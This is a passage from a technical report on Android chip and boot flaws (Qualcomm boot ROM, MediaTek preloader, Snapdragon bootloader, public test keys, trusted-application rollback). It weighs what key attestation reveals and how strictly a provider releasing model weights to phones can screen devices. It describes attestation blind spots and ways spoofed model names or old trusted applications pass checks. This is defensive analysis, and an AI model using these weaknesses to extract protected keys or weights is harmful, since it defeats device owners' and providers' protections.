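Qualcomm included the flaw in its May 2026 bulletin. A summary of the bulletin by ADGM, Abu Dhabi's international financial centre, lists the flaw as critical. According to Kaspersky's *Qualcomm vulnerability* (2026), Qualcomm promised to make all future chips without it.

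The chips are mostly old. Taylor's *Serious Qualcomm Flaw Puts Millions of Android Devices at Risk* dates the phones that used them to about 2014 to 2019 and names the Google Pixel 2, the OnePlus 7 Pro 5G and some versions of Samsung's Galaxy S7 and S8. A provider should read such lists with care, because several of the seven series are modems, and a flaw in a modem's boot ROM does not by itself give an attacker access to the secure world on the main processor. In the OnePlus 7 Pro 5G, for example, the SDX50 handles the 5G connection while a different chip runs Android and the secure world. The MSM8916, by contrast, is the main processor of many budget phones.

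### Why a boot ROM flaw lasts as long as the phone

A software update replaces code in the phone's storage. The boot ROM runs before any of that code and checks whether to accept it, so a flaw in the boot ROM takes effect before the updated code can run. Rollback counters don't help, because they only determine which software the boot ROM rejects after it starts and don't change the boot ROM itself.

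Updates can still protect people who never let their phones out of their hands, by closing the routes malware in Android might use to reach the flaw. A full loss of power may also clear an infection. Kaspersky's researchers could not confirm that malicious code would survive it on the Qualcomm chips. But they warn that a compromised phone can fake a restart, and a remote server cannot detect whether the battery really ran flat.

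DICE can't restore trust remotely either, because it depends on a sound boot ROM. The maker can fix the boot ROM in its next chip, but owners get the fix only by buying a phone with that chip, as Taylor advises owners of the affected Qualcomm phones to do. A model provider can't replace its customers' phones, so its only full remedy is to stop sending keys to those with the flawed ROM.

### MediaTek's preloader

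The preloader is the first program that a MediaTek boot ROM loads from storage. MediaTek's *March 2026 Product Security Bulletin* (2026) describes CVE-2026-20435 as a logic error in the preloader that could let someone read a device's unique identifiers. It lists 35 affected chips, rates the flaw as medium severity and reports no known attacks. An attacker needs physical access but no further privileges, according to Tenable's *CVE-2026-20435* (2026).

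Researchers at Ledger, which makes devices for storing cryptocurrency keys, found the flaw and showed that it exposes more than "unique identifiers". Android Authority's *Security researchers broke into a MediaTek-powered Nothing phone in just 45 seconds* reports that they recovered the PIN of a CMF Phone 1, decrypted its storage and extracted the keys to cryptocurrency wallets, all without starting Android. No published account covers a model key sealed by a trusted application, but such a key would depend on secrets in the same chip, so a provider has no good reason to assume that it would have been safe.

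Ledger's chief technology officer said the problem affected MediaTek phones that run Trustonic's secure-world operating system. Trustonic disputed this in Android Authority's *That major MediaTek security flaw may have affected more Android phones*. It said that the same version of its system had no such problem on other companies' chips, and that not all MediaTek chips used it. MediaTek's bulletin supports Trustonic's account. It places the error in the preloader, which runs before the secure-world operating system, so the flaw may also affect phones with other secure-world systems.

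Ticong (2026), in *875 Million Android Phones Face Risk Due to Hidden Chip Flaw*, puts the number of phones at risk at up to 875 million, about a quarter of all Android smartphones. That figure does not account for updates, and nobody has published a count of the phones that remain vulnerable.

MediaTek gave phone makers a fix on 5 January 2026. It prevents further reading but cannot change values permanently set in the chip, so any such value read before the update is still correct.

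### The Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5 bootloader

In March 2026, owners of some of the newest Android phones began unlocking bootloaders that the makers had tried to keep locked. They used a flaw that Xiaomi's ShadowBlade Security Lab had found in the way phones with Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5 load part of the Android bootloader. Unlocking a phone also required other flaws, which differed between brands. Android Authority's *Qualcomm responds to GBL exploit used on latest Snapdragon flagships* (2026) reports that Qualcomm said it had made fixes available to phone makers in early March and encouraged users to install updates. The site's investigation suggested that flagships from every maker except Samsung were susceptible.

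Qualcomm's *June 2026 Security Bulletin* (2026) lists a boot flaw, CVE-2026-24088, that fits this description. A missing check could let someone with high privileges on the phone load a customised bootloader. Qualcomm notified phone makers on 2 March, which also matches. The bulletin does not say that this is the same flaw, and it credits an individual researcher without mentioning Xiaomi's lab. The affected chips it lists range from the Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5 back to the Snapdragon 625, so if the two flaws are the same, the problem extended well beyond new flagships.

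This failure came late in the start-up sequence. The Android bootloader runs after the secure monitor and the secure-world operating system are in place, so a customised Android bootloader does not by itself expose a model in a trusted application. But it endangers a model in a virtual machine such as ASGARD's, because whoever controls the Android bootloader can replace the hypervisor.

### Phones signed with public test keys

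Android's source code includes test keys for developers, and several makers used them to sign the firmware of phones they sold. Because these keys are public, anyone can sign a modified Android that the phones will accept while locked, without erasing the user's data. The affected phones had processors from more than one chip maker, so the cause was probably careless signing by phone makers, not a flaw in one company's chip. Researchers published the finding in 2025 and knew of no way to repair the phones. They worked with Google to tell the makers, and called for stricter signing procedures and tests to catch the mistake before a phone goes on sale.

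As in the Snapdragon case, the damage starts with Android. Different keys usually sign the secure-world software, so a trusted application on such a phone may be as safe as before.

### Flaws inside the secure world

Secure boot can work correctly and still load a vulnerable secure-world program. In 2020, Cerdeira, Santos and colleagues reviewed TrustZone-based systems from Qualcomm, Trustonic, Huawei, Nvidia and Linaro, using public vulnerability reports and their own firmware analysis. They found critical vulnerabilities across these systems. Some also lacked memory protections that had long been standard in ordinary operating systems, which made programming errors easier to exploit there than in Android.

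Makers fix such errors in updates, but the old program keeps its valid signature. For a 2024 USENIX Security paper, Busch, Mao and Payer collected 35,541 trusted applications from 1,330 firmware images by five phone makers. They identified 37 vulnerabilities and checked whether makers had stopped phones from loading the vulnerable versions. They found severe gaps in rollback prevention across the industry and demonstrated the consequences on fully updated phones with two different secure-world systems.

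The counters that protect a bootloader or an Android release do not automatically cover trusted applications. Each trusted application is a separate signed file and needs its own counter, which the maker must raise after each security fix. An image contains about 27 of these programs, some from outside suppliers, so the maker can easily miss one. Even a provider whose own trusted application has no flaws shares the secure world with all the others.

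Some phones now keep their most sensitive keys in a separate secure processor, but such errors still occur there. Qualcomm's June 2026 bulletin lists two critical flaws, CVE-2026-25276 and CVE-2026-25277, in the StrongBox software on its secure processor. Both are memory errors that local software with low privileges could exploit. The listed chips include the Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5. Qualcomm found the flaws itself and notified phone makers in April. A provider that accepts only StrongBox attestations relies on this software to protect the signing key, even though the model itself would not run in StrongBox.

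Ways of responding to secure-world flaws have improved more than the secure-world software itself. Remote Key Provisioning lets Google cut off phones it knows are running compromised software, and Google can use DICE to detect an outdated secure-world operating system. Neither necessarily covers trusted applications that the secure world loads after start-up.

### What an attestation would still show

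The table below compares the Android cases. None of the bulletins describes the effect on attestation, so the comparison is based on the published attestation fields and on where the phone gets their values.

| What happened | What the certificate would probably show | What a provider could check |
|---|---|---|
| The owner unlocked the phone by the maker's own method | Unlocked, with boot state "Unverified" | The lock state |
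| The maker fixed a flaw, but the phone lacks the update and nobody has exploited it | Locked and "Verified", with old patch levels | A minimum patch level |
| Somebody used the flaw to control the Android bootloader | Possibly locked, "Verified" and up to date | Nothing reliable |
| The maker signed Android with a public test key | Locked and "Verified", with the hash of the test key | The hash in verifiedBootKey |
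| An updated phone loaded an old trusted application | Locked, "Verified" and up to date | Nothing in the certificate |
| Somebody exploited the boot ROM | Possibly everything the provider hopes to see | The phone's model, with reservations |

The second and third rows can describe the same phone on different days. Because the bootloader supplies the patch levels, checking them works well for finding outdated phones that have not been compromised, but much less well for finding a phone whose owner has already exploited the flaw.

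Some exploited phones report their true state. For example, an enthusiast who used the Snapdragon flaw to install another version of Android may not mind the phone reporting that it is unlocked.

The test-key case is the easiest to handle on the server. The test keys are public, so a provider can compute their hashes and reject any certificate that contains one. A server that checks only for "Verified" and a locked bootloader would miss the problem.

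For boot ROM flaws, the provider has to screen phones by model. An Android app can ask for the phone's brand and model in its attestation, and the server can compare them with a list of vulnerable models. But KeyMint supplies the model name from the secure world, which an attacker may control through a boot ROM flaw. An attacker with a listed phone may therefore be able to report a different model and pass the check, while honest owners of listed phones will reliably be excluded.

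For the oldest phones, it works better to check which root the attestation certificate comes from. Most of those with the affected Qualcomm chips went on sale before Google introduced Remote Key Provisioning, and some before Android had key attestation. A provider that accepts only certificates issued under Google's new root will exclude nearly all of them, whatever model name they report.

### How long a patch takes to arrive

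A fix passes from the chip maker to the phone maker and then to the customer. The public dates cover only the beginning of this process:

| Flaw | Chip maker learned of it | Phone makers heard | Public bulletin |
|---|---|---|---|
| MediaTek, CVE-2026-20435 | Not published | 5 January 2026 (with a fix) | 2 March 2026 |
| Qualcomm, CVE-2026-24088 | 18 January 2026 | 2 March 2026 | 1 June 2026 |
| Qualcomm boot ROM, CVE-2026-25262 | March 2025 | Not published | May 2026 |

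Phone makers had 56 days' notice before MediaTek's bulletin and 91 days' notice before Qualcomm's June bulletin. This protects customers if phone makers use the time to ship updates. But neither chip maker can install updates on customers' phones, and Qualcomm's bulletin refers owners to the phone's manufacturer for patch status. Ticong notes that cheaper phones often get updates last, and many of the MediaTek chips are in cheap and mid-range phones.

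Suppose the speech-recognition provider reads MediaTek's bulletin on 2 March and immediately requires a March patch level. A customer whose phone maker releases the update in June loses the app for three months, unless the phone already holds a sealed key. A customer whose phone no longer gets updates loses it permanently. If the provider waits until June, customers who get the update that month keep their access, but a dishonest customer has three more months to request the key from a vulnerable phone.

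Some owners also postpone updates on purpose. Android Authority pointed out that Qualcomm's fix would close the route to unlocking, and suggested that enthusiasts who understood the risks might want to delay installing it. An old patch level can therefore mean that the maker is slow, the owner is careless, or the owner wants control of the phone, and the certificate looks the same in each case.

### When the attacker owns the phone

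Chip makers often point out that an attacker needs physical access. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which MediaTek and Qualcomm both use, builds this argument into its numbers. For a flaw like MediaTek's, version 3.1 calculates:

- exploitability = 8.22 × access × complexity × privileges × interaction
- score = impact + exploitability, rounded up to one decimal place

The preloader flaw has an impact of 3.60. Its complexity factor is 0.77, and the other two are 0.85 each, because the attacker needs no privileges and no help from the user. Only the access factor remains:

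| Where the attacker has to be | Access factor | Exploitability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| In possession of the phone | 0.20 | 0.91 | 4.6 (medium) |
| Anywhere on the internet | 0.85 | 3.89 | 7.5 (high) |

The lower score is reasonable for ordinary users, since a thief has to steal phones one at a time. But a person who wants a model's weights already has the phone, so the model provider should treat the flaw as at least as serious as one with the higher score.

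MediaTek made the argument about physical access explicitly after an earlier finding by the same team. Ledger's *Is Your Smartphone's Hardware Safe?* (2025) reports that two engineers gained control of the boot ROM on MediaTek's Dimensity 7300 by physically disturbing the chip while it ran. MediaTek replied that such attacks were out of scope for the chip, which it had designed for consumer products and not for uses such as finance. It said that products needing more protection should have their own countermeasures.

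That is a fair statement about consumer phones. The attack needed specialised equipment and took two experienced engineers about three months, which is far more effort than most phone thieves would make to get one stranger's photos. But a model provider that releases valuable weights to such a phone is relying on the chip for protection that its maker has disclaimed. The effort required is also a poor barrier after the first success, because the engineers could then repeat the attack in minutes, and a thief needs only one copy of the weights.

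Apple's assurances likewise fail when the thief is the phone's owner. The passcode keeps strangers out of the Secure Enclave, but the owner knows it. A restart removes the changes, but by then the owner will have copied the weights to another machine.

The makers' reply holds for some of the threats a provider might face. These phones still defend well against malware that tries to collect models from thousands of phones over the internet, and against a competitor who has no phone with the app. They also make an attack harder for a casual customer, who may lack the skill or patience for it. That may be enough for a provider with an inexpensive model.

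### How strict a provider can afford to be

A provider can refuse old chips, old patch levels, factory attestation keys and phones from makers that update slowly. Each refusal has a definite cost in honest customers. The benefit is harder to estimate, because the thief chooses which phone to use:

cost of theft = the lowest (price of the phone + cost of defeating it) among all phones the provider accepts

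Suppose the speech-recognition provider has a million customers and considers adding its rules in this order. The numbers of customers are invented:

| Rule added | Customers still accepted | A weak phone that might still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Locked bootloader and "Verified" | 950,000 | An old phone with a Qualcomm boot ROM flaw |
| Certificate from Google's new root | 600,000 | A newer MediaTek phone without the January fix |
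| March 2026 patch level | 400,000 | An updated phone with a Dimensity 7300 |
| No phones with a known boot ROM weakness | 300,000 | A phone with a flaw that nobody has published |

The provider has turned away 70% of its customers by the last row. The third rule excludes 200,000 of them, yet someone able to attack the Dimensity 7300 physically could still find a phone the provider accepts. Excluding most vulnerable models gives little protection if a thief can buy one that is still accepted. The third rule is therefore worth adding only if the next weakest phone is much harder to defeat than the one it excludes.

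Owners of cheap phones wait longer for updates and stop receiving them sooner, so a strict rule mainly excludes customers with less money. Some of them bought their phone last year and have no say over when its maker ships a fix.

Providers can make the choice less stark by varying what they release, without having to decide whether an individual customer is honest. A phone that passes the strictest rules could receive the full model, and one that fails could receive a smaller model that would matter less if it leaked. The provider could also run the full model on its own servers for customers with older phones, but those customers would need a connection and the provider would receive their recordings.

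New rules also apply only to future requests. Qualcomm learned of its boot ROM flaw in March 2025, and Kaspersky published the advisory 13 months later. A provider that sent keys to those phones in the meantime was following the best public information, and it could do nothing about those keys once the advisory appeared.
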